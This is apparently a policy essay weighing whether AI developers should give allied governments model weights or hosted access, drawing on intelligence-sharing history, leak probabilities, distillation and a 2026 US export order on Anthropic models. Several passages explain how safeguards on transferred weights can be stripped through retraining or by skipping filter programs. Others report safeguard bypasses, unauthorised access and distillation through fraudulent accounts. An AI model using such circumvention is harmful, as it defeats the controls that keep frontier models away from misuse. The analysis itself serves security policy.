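| What the holder can do | Decipher messages in one Japanese cipher | Search and filter its own intercepted communications | Get help with almost any task that the model can handle |
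| What the holder must supply | Intercepted messages, cipher settings, trained operators | Intercepted data, computers, trained analysts | AI chips, electricity, engineers |
| What another copy costs the giver | A whole machine | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| How the giver limited its risk | Kept its own ciphers out of the exchange | Relied on unenforceable promises and a competent intermediary | Depends on the agreement |

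Intelligence partners have shared capabilities, but those capabilities did particular jobs. The giver of a Purple replica could list most of the ways the recipient might misuse it. Even with XKeyscore, the giver could state the main danger, that the Germans might search for Americans, and write a promise about it. A developer cannot draw up such a list for a general model, and testers continue to find abilities in models after their release.

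### Can a supplier sanitise a model?

Agencies often reduce the risk of sharing a report by sanitising it, which means rewriting it so that readers cannot tell how the agency got the information. If a report gave a regiment's position along with the exact wording and transmission time of an intercepted order, readers could work out that somebody was reading the regiment's messages. A sanitised version would state only that the regiment was thought to be near a certain town, which a commander could still act on.

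The October 1956 redraft by representatives of NSA and GCHQ, which their two boards had still to approve, would let units without secure communications send certain lower-grade intercept material in plain language if the operational need was urgent. Where possible, they would have to send it as orders that told troops where to go but not why, so that nobody could trace the contents to an intercept.

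An editor can remove evidence of the source from an intelligence report because the commander needs only the information itself. Removing it makes it harder for the reader to judge how far to trust the report, but the main content survives.

A model is harder to edit than an intelligence report. Its supplier may want to conceal how it was made, but will usually worry more about what people could do with it, and the ability the ally wants is often the one the supplier fears. A model that helps a ministry find faults in its own software can help somebody else find faults to attack. These abilities are spread across billions of numbers, so nobody can remove a model's knowledge of viruses the way an editor cuts a passage from a report. Developers have techniques for suppressing particular knowledge in a finished model, but further training has often brought it back.

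Instead of editing the model, the supplier could distill it into a smaller one that keeps part of its ability and runs on fewer chips. But the ally can already download open-weight models for free. If the best of these are about four months behind the frontier, the smaller model must be less than four months behind to be worth having. If the supplier kept a three-month lead over its export version, the ally would gain a one-month advantage over open-weight models.

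A developer can also make a narrower model by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This suits biology better than computer security. A tax office doesn't need a model that knows much about viruses, but a cyber-defence agency needs one that understands attacks. A holder with the right data and enough expertise can still teach the model what the developer left out, though that takes much more effort than switching off a filter and will be too much for some holders.

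The supplier can also add safeguards without changing the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so one version can refuse help that the other gives. When a company runs both on its own computers, this works rather like issuing two editions of a report, because customers cannot reach the safeguards to change them.

If the company gave an ally the weights, the ally would also control the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that inspect requests and answers, and whoever operates the system can choose not to run them. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, and the holder can undo them with further training, which costs very little compared with the original training. An ally that held the safer version of a model would therefore have most of what it needed to produce a less restricted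 one.

Some proposals would have the supplier keep its strongest model at home and send partners a limited "export-grade" version, but the partners may be able to remove the limits. The same term was used for encryption in the 1990s, when American rules allowed companies to sell strong encryption at home but generally only weak encryption abroad. The export edition of Netscape's web browser normally used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations, few enough for the computers of the time to try them all. But the browser still contained the code for strong encryption, because it was allowed to use strong encryption with approved sites such as banks. A free program called Fortify modified the browser to use strong encryption everywhere.

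An export model that has the full ability behind a set of safeguards is like that browser. One that never acquired the ability is better protected but less useful to the ally. Anyone proposing an export model should specify which kind, since the security of the plan depends on it.

Safeguards on transferred weights would still help if the partner government chose to keep them. They would stop its employees and citizens from misusing the model, as long as only a few trusted engineers could alter it. They would not restrain a thief, or the government itself if it changed its mind. Sealed deployment offers more protection, because a partner that cannot extract the weights or load altered software cannot retrain the model, so the safeguards last as long as the equipment keeps people out.

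### What the recipient has to bring

A country that receives model weights does not yet have a working AI system. The XKeyscore terms specified who would buy the hardware, install and maintain the program, and train people. According to Die Zeit, it took a year and a half before a test version could run at the BfV's offices in Berlin, and the delay came from negotiating the terms. In 1941 the Americans sent Rosen along with the Purple replica, which was useless without Japanese messages and the right settings for them.

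Using a frontier model mainly requires computing power. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, so the file is 1,000 gigabytes. If a chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, it takes five chips to hold the model, and in practice more, because the chips also need working memory. If a server with eight chips can run the model and produces 2,000 words a second in total, it would produce about 173 million words a day running continuously.

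A government may need more than that, because a model working through a long task may write a great deal that nobody reads, such as notes to itself and drafts of programs. If 50,000 officials each used it to produce 100,000 words a day, the total would be 5 billion words a day, which would take about 29 servers with 232 chips in total. They would need several times as many if most of the work fell within office hours. These numbers are invented, and real ones vary a lot with the model and the chip, but they show why a gift of weights can cost the supplier little and still leave the recipient with a large bill.

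The recipient also needs engineers who can spread a model across many chips, keep it running, notice when its answers get worse and protect the weights. Such people are scarce in most governments. The recipient could hire a commercial cloud company for this work, but it would then rely on an outside supplier again, and it may have wanted the weights to avoid that.

Running a very large model takes so much computing power that a small criminal group that stole the weights might struggle to use them at any scale. This gives a supplier some reassurance about theft, but much less about theft by a rival state. A government with its own data centres and AI companies could put a stolen copy to work quickly, perhaps more quickly than the ally it stole from.

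## Copying and the cost of a leak

A hacker who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place, as a spy does when he photographs a report. Both get a perfect copy, and the owner may not learn of the theft for years. Weights are somewhat harder to steal, because an official can remember a report and repeat it, but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. Sending the 1,000-gigabyte file from the earlier example over a 100-megabit line takes about 22 hours, so a developer that limits and monitors its outgoing network traffic has a chance of noticing. An insider who can plug in a drive has an easier time, because a drive that holds the whole file fits in a pocket.

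The larger difference is in what a thief can do with a stolen copy and what the owner can do about it.

### What a leak of documents costs

A leaked report reveals a fact and often a clue to its source. The adversary can then change its plans, replace a code or arrest an agent. The country that lost the source has to find another, which may take years, and some losses are permanent. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling Moscow the names of Soviet citizens who worked for the United States, and Moscow executed about ten of them.

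Snowden's disclosures of 2013 were mainly documents such as slides, manuals and internal memos. They revealed to everyone, including the agencies' targets, much about how the NSA and GCHQ collected intelligence. Google and Yahoo encrypted the traffic between their data centres after newspapers reported that the agencies were tapping it. In 2016 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives, which was severely critical of Snowden, estimated that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on limiting the damage and would eventually spend billions. Admiral Michael Rogers, who became director of the NSA in 2014, said that year that he was not calling the damage catastrophic.

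Even on the committee's account, the agencies could rebuild much of what they lost. People who read the documents also learned what the agencies do, such as the NSA tapping a cable, without gaining the ability to do it themselves.

### EternalBlue

The closest intelligence parallel to a leak of weights is the loss of EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. Former officials have told reporters that the tool was the NSA's, but the agency has not confirmed this. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017, and how the group got it is still not publicly known. Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited a month earlier.

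On 12 May hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England, and health officials estimated that it had led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department later estimated that it had cost the service £92 million. Private estimates of the worldwide cost reach several billion dollars, but none is based on a full count.

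NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, followed in June. The White House estimated its damage at about $10 billion. EternalBlue does not account for all of that damage, because NotPetya also had other ways of spreading.

North Korea and Russia thus used an American capability without developing it, and for purposes the NSA would never have approved. Whoever stole a model's weights could do the same. Much of the damage also fell on others who had no say in how the NSA guarded its tools, including hospitals in a Five Eyes country. A supplier and an ally that agree to share a model will consider their own losses if it leaks, but many of the victims could be elsewhere.

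Any computer with Microsoft's patch was safe from EternalBlue, though, and most victims of WannaCry hadn't installed it. Defenders can also fix the flaws that a stolen model finds, one at a time, but no patch can stop the model from looking for others. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations report on models whose developers publish the weights, says that such models have "no undo button", and the same is true of weights that a thief has published.

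In other ways EternalBlue was worse. It worked on ordinary computers, whereas a large model needs a great many chips. Using a hacking tool also means sending it to the target, who may capture it, while someone who uses a model sends out only its answers. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of tools from the same collection at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, perhaps after rebuilding them from an attack the group had observed. EternalBlue is good evidence of how others reuse a leaked capability, but not of how likely a leak of weights is or how much harm it would do.

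### Each new holder

Every partner that holds a copy is another place from which the weights can escape. Suppose that n partners hold them, that each has a probability p of losing them in a given year, and that the losses are independent, meaning that one holder's loss makes another's neither more nor less likely. Each holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one loss is therefore

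1 − (1 − p)^n.

If five holders each have a 2% chance of leaking the weights, and those chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. The 2% is invented, since nobody has a reliable figure.

How long the weights must be guarded matters as much as the number of holders. If the partners only need to protect a four-month lead, and the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of a loss in that time is about 3.3%. If the model could still help somebody make a biological weapon ten years later, the partners have to guard it for ten years, and the chance of at least one loss rises to about 64%.

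The holders' risks are unlikely to be independent. Partners may buy the same chips, run the same software and hire the same cloud company, so one flaw could expose them all. Shared flaws alone would not make a leak more likely than the formula suggests. If all five holders had the same 2% risk and always failed together, the chance of a leak would be only 2%. But the formula also treats each holder's risk as fixed, while a capable attacker will look for the holder with the weakest security. One success is enough, because every holder has the whole file. Networks that connect the partners may also let the attacker move from one to the next.

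Here is a group in which one member is much weaker than the rest:

| Yearly risk of each holder | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|
| Four holders at 1%, one at 15% | 18.3% |
| The four strong holders halve their risk | 16.7% |
| The weak holder halves its risk | 11.1% |

Security spending does far more good at the weakest holder than at the others. The Five Eyes can limit the damage from a weak holder by dividing what they know, so that a partner that loses its files loses only the part it had. This has not always worked. British officials told a court in 2013 that material from Edward Snowden included some 58,000 highly classified British documents, which Britain lost through a contractor for the United States, the largest partner.

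Two early weight leaks also came from people the developer had given access. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. Neither model was dangerous enough for the leak to matter much, but both companies had shared weights on terms that one person could break.

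How much risk an ally adds depends on how safe the weights were already. If the developer has a 10% chance of losing them in a year, sharing them with a careful ally that has a 2% chance raises the total only to 11.8%. Sharing them with an ally that also has a 10% chance raises it to 19%.

### How well developers guard weights

The usual standard for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways of attacking weights, sorted attackers by their means, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and described five levels of security. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and level 5 should stop most of the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of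 closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Transferring weights to an ally works against both recommendations, because it puts copies on more systems and gives more people access.

Developers have probably improved their security since then, but not enough to stop a determined state. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. The newsletter attacksurfaceai had already placed the leading companies at roughly level 3 in *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026).

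An ally might therefore ask why it should meet a standard that the supplier does not. It might even protect the weights better than the supplier does. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that even developing the option of protecting some weights against states could take years, because models in large-scale use by untrusted users are hard to protect. A government that ran a model for a few thousand vetted officials, on a network cut off from the internet, would have an easier task than a company with millions of customers.

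Hosted access can also fail. According to the newsletter, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. The weakest-holder problem applies here too, but the group could use the model without possessing it, and a company can end that kind of access by closing the account.

Allies do not yet have common security rules for sharing model weights, whereas the November 1945 draft of what became the UKUSA Agreement bound every recipient of shared intelligence to the same rules. RUSI (2026), a London defence institute, studied the access that outside testers get to frontier models. It found that access varies enormously between countries, companies and bilateral agreements, with no common framework for granting it, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled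 with security gaps*. In the United States, the think tank IFP has recommended that the military, the intelligence agencies and CAISI agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. If an ally adopted the same guidelines, the supplier could at least check whether the ally was following them.

Weights have an advantage over other secrets because they are a single thing to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the 2024 framework to the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and a brief chat or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. The researchers count 44 ways of attacking them and conclude that RAND's proposed protections can reduce the risk substantially, even though insights are harder to protect than weights. Intelligence is more like know-how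 than weights in this respect. An ally could guard a model's weights well while its engineers talked too freely about how to build one.

### Distillation

A supplier that does not share its weights can still lose some of its model's abilities through distillation, in which a copier trains another model on the answers of the supplier's model without getting the weights. The copier needs a fairly capable model to start with, chips to train it on and time to collect the answers, and gains only the abilities that show in those answers. Distillation is therefore a slow and partial leak, and the supplier can interrupt it by closing the copier's accounts, if it recognises them.

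American developers say that Chinese companies have done this on a very large scale. OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to the online law and policy journal Just Security. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so each account could have looked ordinary.

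The American government then took up the accusation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the firms develop models (quoted in The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese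 AI firms*).

China denies the allegations. Its embassy in Washington said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights" (TechRadar, 2026). Beijing has also promised countermeasures if Washington uses the allegations to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also notes that American companies arguably trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles, and cites a claim that an American developer, Thinking Machines, used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the false accounts and the evasion of controls.

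The accusers have a commercial or strategic interest in the matter, but the denials do not explain the accounts. It remains uncertain how much the copying achieved. The number of exchanges measures how much the firms asked, but not how much of their models' ability came from the answers rather than from their own engineers.

For allies, the more practical worry is that their records could be used to copy the model. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of conversations held through legitimate accounts, a practice that suppliers can hardly detect. The imaginary government in the last section, whose 50,000 officials generate 5 billion words a day, would produce about as much text in a day or two as the "billions of tokens" in the advisory. Much of it would be useless to a copier, but an ally with hosted access would still have to guard the model's old answers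 as well as its own passwords, even when the answers contained no secrets. It could not sanitise them as an agency sanitises a report, because the quality that makes the answers useful to the ally is also what a copier wants.

### If open models are nearly as good

Many people doubt that a leak would matter much when anyone can download a model only months behind the best. Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top American models overall but beats some of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need models comparable to the attackers'.

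Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, gives the doubters some theoretical support. In his model, the cost of reproducing an ability falls once somebody has demonstrated it, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Controls that raise the cost delay this for a limited time. He would use that time to build defences and to guard the other things an attacker needs to do harm with the ability, which may stay scarce even after the models are common.

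The objection holds for a model that open-weight models have already matched. But the ally then gains as little from receiving the weights as a thief does from stealing them, unless the ally distrusts the open-weight models because of where they come from. So there is less reason to share weights when a leak would do less harm.

The gain of a few months also depends on there being only one theft. A thief who stayed inside an ally's network could copy each new model as it arrived, and the supplier would have no lead over him for as long as he went unnoticed. If he worked for a state, he would have no reason to publish what he took, so nobody would get the kind of warning that the Shadow Brokers gave by publishing EternalBlue.

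Stolen weights would also save a rival the chips needed for training. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, made this argument about American open-weight models in *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report. It feared these models could undercut US controls on chip exports. The agency admitted the added risk to military and intelligence research was unknown, and it also thought open weights could strengthen alliances.

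The open-weight models may be close to the frontier partly because of distillation. If the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of how the six Chinese firms develop their models, successful measures against it would widen the gap. Stolen weights would then be worth more to a rival, and an ally's copy would need better protection.

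## Whether access can be withdrawn

A supplier cannot recall stolen weights, and it cannot reliably recall weights it has given to an ally. Revocability is the supplier's power to end a partner's use of what it has shared. Intelligence reports aren't revocable, yet the Five Eyes have managed without a court to hear complaints, and the 1946 agreement let either side leave at any time by giving notice. Members can penalize one another by withholding future reports.

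### Stopping the flow of intelligence

A partner that leaks an ally's intelligence report keeps the report but may receive no more. It feels the loss quickly because much of the intelligence it already has will soon be out of date. The supplier doesn't have to prove anything in court, and it can choose how much to withhold and for how long.

A country can stop sharing intelligence with an ally, as the United States largely did with New Zealand in 1985. David Lange's Labour government had taken office the year before, promising to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of New Zealand's ports. The American navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. When the United States asked to send the destroyer USS Buchanan, which could carry them, New Zealand refused on 4 February 1985. The United States cancelled joint exercises and stopped most of the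 military intelligence it had been sending to New Zealand. In August 1986 it also suspended its promise to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, their 1951 security treaty with Australia.

Despite the cut, New Zealand's parliament wrote the ban into law in 1987, and the law is still in force. Australia kept exchanging intelligence with New Zealand, but it could not pass on American reports without permission. The signals-intelligence agencies also kept working together, though outsiders dispute how much. The journalist Nicky Hager argued in 1996 that this cooperation had largely continued. Leaked American cables date the full restoration of intelligence ties to August 2009, more than 24 years after the cut.

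The American pause in sharing with Ukraine was much shorter. President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled publicly at the White House on 28 February 2025, and on 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had used American intelligence to choose targets for long-range rockets and to get early warning of Russian missiles. The United States resumed sharing on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Around the same time, Russian troops retook most of the land Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. The pause probably made that land harder to defend, but the Russian advance had begun earlier, so it is hard to know how much difference the pause made.

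Neither country had mishandled a secret. Washington cut off intelligence to get its way in an unrelated dispute, so these cases are good evidence that a supplier can stop sharing and that the recipient suffers when it does. They are weaker evidence that fear of a cutoff makes partners guard secrets well, which is the effect that matters for AI. The agencies don't publish cases in which a partner protected secrets because it was afraid of losing access.

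### When the threat is enough

The theory of repeated games, which studies people who deal with each other again and again, gives a condition for when such a threat works. Suppose a partner would gain G, once, by breaking the terms. The supplier then cuts it off, and it loses F in every later period. A period could be a month or a year. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the partner values something in the next period compared with having it now. The loss in the next period is worth dF today, the one after that d²F, and so on. These add up to dF/(1 − d), so the partner keeps the terms if

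G ≤ dF/(1 − d).

The right-hand side is the deterrent. A partner with a low d, such as a government that expects to lose the next election, cares less about future losses, so the same threat deters it less.

In an invented example, d is 0.9 and a partner could gain 40 by breaking the terms, perhaps by secretly using the model for something it had promised not to do. Up-to-date models are worth 10 to the partner in each period. With only hosted access, it loses all 10 when the supplier closes its account, whereas with the weights it loses future models but keeps a model worth 8.

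| | Hosted access | After a weight transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of good standing, each period | 10 | 10 |
| Value of what the partner keeps after a cut | 0 | 8 |
| Loss each period, F | 10 | 2 |
| Deterrent, 0.9 × F ÷ 0.1 | 90 | 18 |
| Gain from breaking the terms, G | 40 | 40 |
| Does the threat hold? | Yes | No |

The threat would hold after a transfer only if F were at least about 4.4, so the model the partner keeps could be worth no more than about 5.6 of the 10.

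The condition also assumes that the supplier notices every breach. If it notices only half, both deterrents halve, to 45 and 9. Hosted access still meets the condition, and the supplier is more likely to notice a breach there because the partner's requests run through the supplier's computers. A partner that runs the weights itself can misuse them without the supplier seeing it.

A supplier could raise F by threatening to withhold something besides AI. If the ally in the example would also lose intelligence worth 3 in each period, F after a transfer would be 5 and the deterrent 45, which is just enough. This suggests that the Five Eyes members would be safer recipients of weights than countries with less to lose, even if weights are nothing like intelligence reports. But such a threat would also put the intelligence relationship at risk in every dispute over a model.

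The same condition helps explain the two cut-offs. Ukraine was at war and stood to lose a great deal each week, and it accepted the American proposal within six days. For New Zealand, F was small because it was at peace and could still get intelligence from Australia, and G was large because it cared a lot about its policy.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the United States cut off its allies' access to an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations for cyber defence, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic had already given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to 200 institutions in 15 countries, including US allies, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The EU had just negotiated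 access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The rule applied both abroad and in the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that same day, including Americans. Its other models stayed on.

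Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. It thought the report did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, but it complied. Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason, which was his fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions another report, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but cautions that it rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

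After two weeks of negotiation, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of "certain trusted partners" without a licence. The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, which remained switched off. Allied governments therefore had no more access than before, although Washington had justified the order by saying that hostile states might get hold of the models.

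Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had added a safeguard and promised the US government earlier access to its strongest new models, prompt warnings about misuse and more joint research. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for the international partners in Project Glasswing.

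### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department has long been able to send a company a private "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has used these letters fairly regularly, according to Just Security, to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but applying one to a commercial AI model was new.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

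Critics found the second provision a poor fit. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review points out that the provision concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered almost everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, including people in Britain and Canada. The essay adds that the letter did not explain what military intelligence services could do with the models. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the fear had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for responding with a worldwide licence requirement.

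It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that it does not count remote use of software as an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), however, calls the legal authority "plausible" and treats the facts as the unclear part.

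A lawsuit challenged the department's power to issue the order, but it ended before a judge ruled on the question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down. Legion had built its product around Fable 5, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. It argued that the order went beyond the department's powers under the export law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because its competitors would not wait for it (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion dropped the case in early July, once the government had rescinded the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026).

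According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

The law is clearer about weights than about hosted access. Sending a file abroad is an ordinary export, and a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration has chosen not to enforce, would have controlled the weights of advanced models. The American government's legal position is therefore strongest just before a weight transfer, when it can refuse permission. Just after the transfer, it has the least practical ability to withdraw access. Its legal power over hosted access is uncertain, but that made no practical difference to those who lost access to the models in June.

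### Why the switch worked

The order took effect within hours because Anthropic had never given its allied users the weights. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights in the United States, as Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Anthropic only had to stop answering requests, and nobody had to recover copies abroad or persuade a foreign government to cooperate.

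If the British government had been running Mythos 5 on its own chips, with its own engineers, the same letter would have stopped updates and technical help from Anthropic, but the model would have kept working. The US government could have claimed that American export law still applied to the copy, threatened penalties against the companies involved, or held back new chips. These measures all take time, and an ally can contest them while it keeps using the model.

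Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, suggests that Europe build data centres and rent them to American developers, who are short of computing power and would then have more to lose from cutting off access. A reader commented on the essay that the order had followed the company, not the location of its servers, so Europe could host every machine and still lose access. The reader is right about control, since the company can switch off a hosted model wherever the computers are, but this doesn't quite answer Shamir's point that a cut would then hurt the American side more. He compares this with Nvidia, which he says got permission to sell chips to China because the Chinese market mattered so much.

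Whether the supplier can withdraw access to a sealed deployment depends on how often the equipment needs a new key. If it needs one every day, the supplier can end the service within a day. If it needs one only once, the supplier can prevent the host from copying the weights but not from using them. The partners could agree on something in between, such as keys that keep working for a fixed time after the last renewal, so that an ally would have time to find a replacement.

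The earlier condition also limits how much notice a supplier can give before withdrawing access if it still wants to deter a breach. If a sealed model keeps its full value of 10 for N periods after a breach and then stops, the deterrent is 90 × 0.9^N. That is about 43 after seven periods, more than the 40 the partner would gain, but only about 39 after eight. If a period is a month, the supplier could promise this partner up to seven months' notice, but it would have to accept seven months of misuse if the deterrent failed.

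### What allies wanted afterwards

Politicians in allied countries mostly saw the order as a warning about dependence. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects many of their reactions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them, and the country's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national defence. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and the UK. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, raised a similar concern about relying too much on certain models, according to the news site Catenaa.

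Cyber-security experts objected as well as politicians. According to the German Marshall Fund, more than 100 senior American and allied experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. The fund also found that trust between American and European cyber-security specialists survived the dispute.

Shamir thought the immediate damage to Europe was small because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and about as good as Fable 5, open-weight models were only months behind, and few European public services depended on American models. But a week after he wrote, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the US government's request (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). An ally that plans to switch from one American supplier to another is therefore relying on Washington not to restrict both at once.

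A supplier can't switch off an ally's copy of the weights. This makes the copy valuable to an ally worried about losing access, because it protects against an unreasonable cutoff. It is risky for the supplier because it also protects against a justified one. An ally that accepts hosted access has to trust the supplier to withdraw it only for good cause. None of the allied users who lost access to Fable 5 in June had broken any terms.

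The risk of being cut off regardless of behaviour also weakens the deterrent. Suppose an ally believes that in each period there is a 10% chance that the supplier will cut it off for good, whatever it does. Good behaviour then preserves the supply from one period to the next only 90% of the time, so the 0.9 in the condition becomes 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The deterrent under hosted access falls from 90 to about 43. If the chance is 15%, it falls to about 33, and this ally would do better to break the terms. The power to cut off access is most useful to the supplier when partners can predict what will trigger it. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" after the controls ended. He was concerned about industry, but the point applies to allies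 as well.

Cut-offs also encourage allies to make themselves harder to threaten. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage in the short term but lead allies to depend on it less. If the ally in the example built or found a substitute worth 6, F under hosted access would fall to 4 and the deterrent to 36, less than the 40 the ally could gain.

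### If the supplier keeps making better models

A supporter of weight transfer can reply that models date quickly, so the partner's copy would not stay worth 8 forever, as the example assumes. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 within three months and now sells Claude Fable 5.2. A partner that broke the terms would keep an ageing model while partners in good standing received better ones. On this view, weights resemble intelligence after all, because the partner needs the next delivery.

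Suppose the copy is worth 8 in the first period after access is cut and loses a tenth of its remaining value in each later period. The partner loses 2 in the first period, 2.8 in the second and about 3.5 in the third, and the loss keeps growing towards 10. The total deterrent is about 52, more than the 40 needed for the threat to hold. The threat just holds even if the copy loses only about 5% of its value per period.

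How much value a partner's copy would lose depends on what the partner uses it for. For a ministry that only sorts letters with the model, F stays at 2 and the deterrent at 18, but a cyber-defence agency would lose much more. A supplier considering a transfer should therefore ask what the ally needs the model for.

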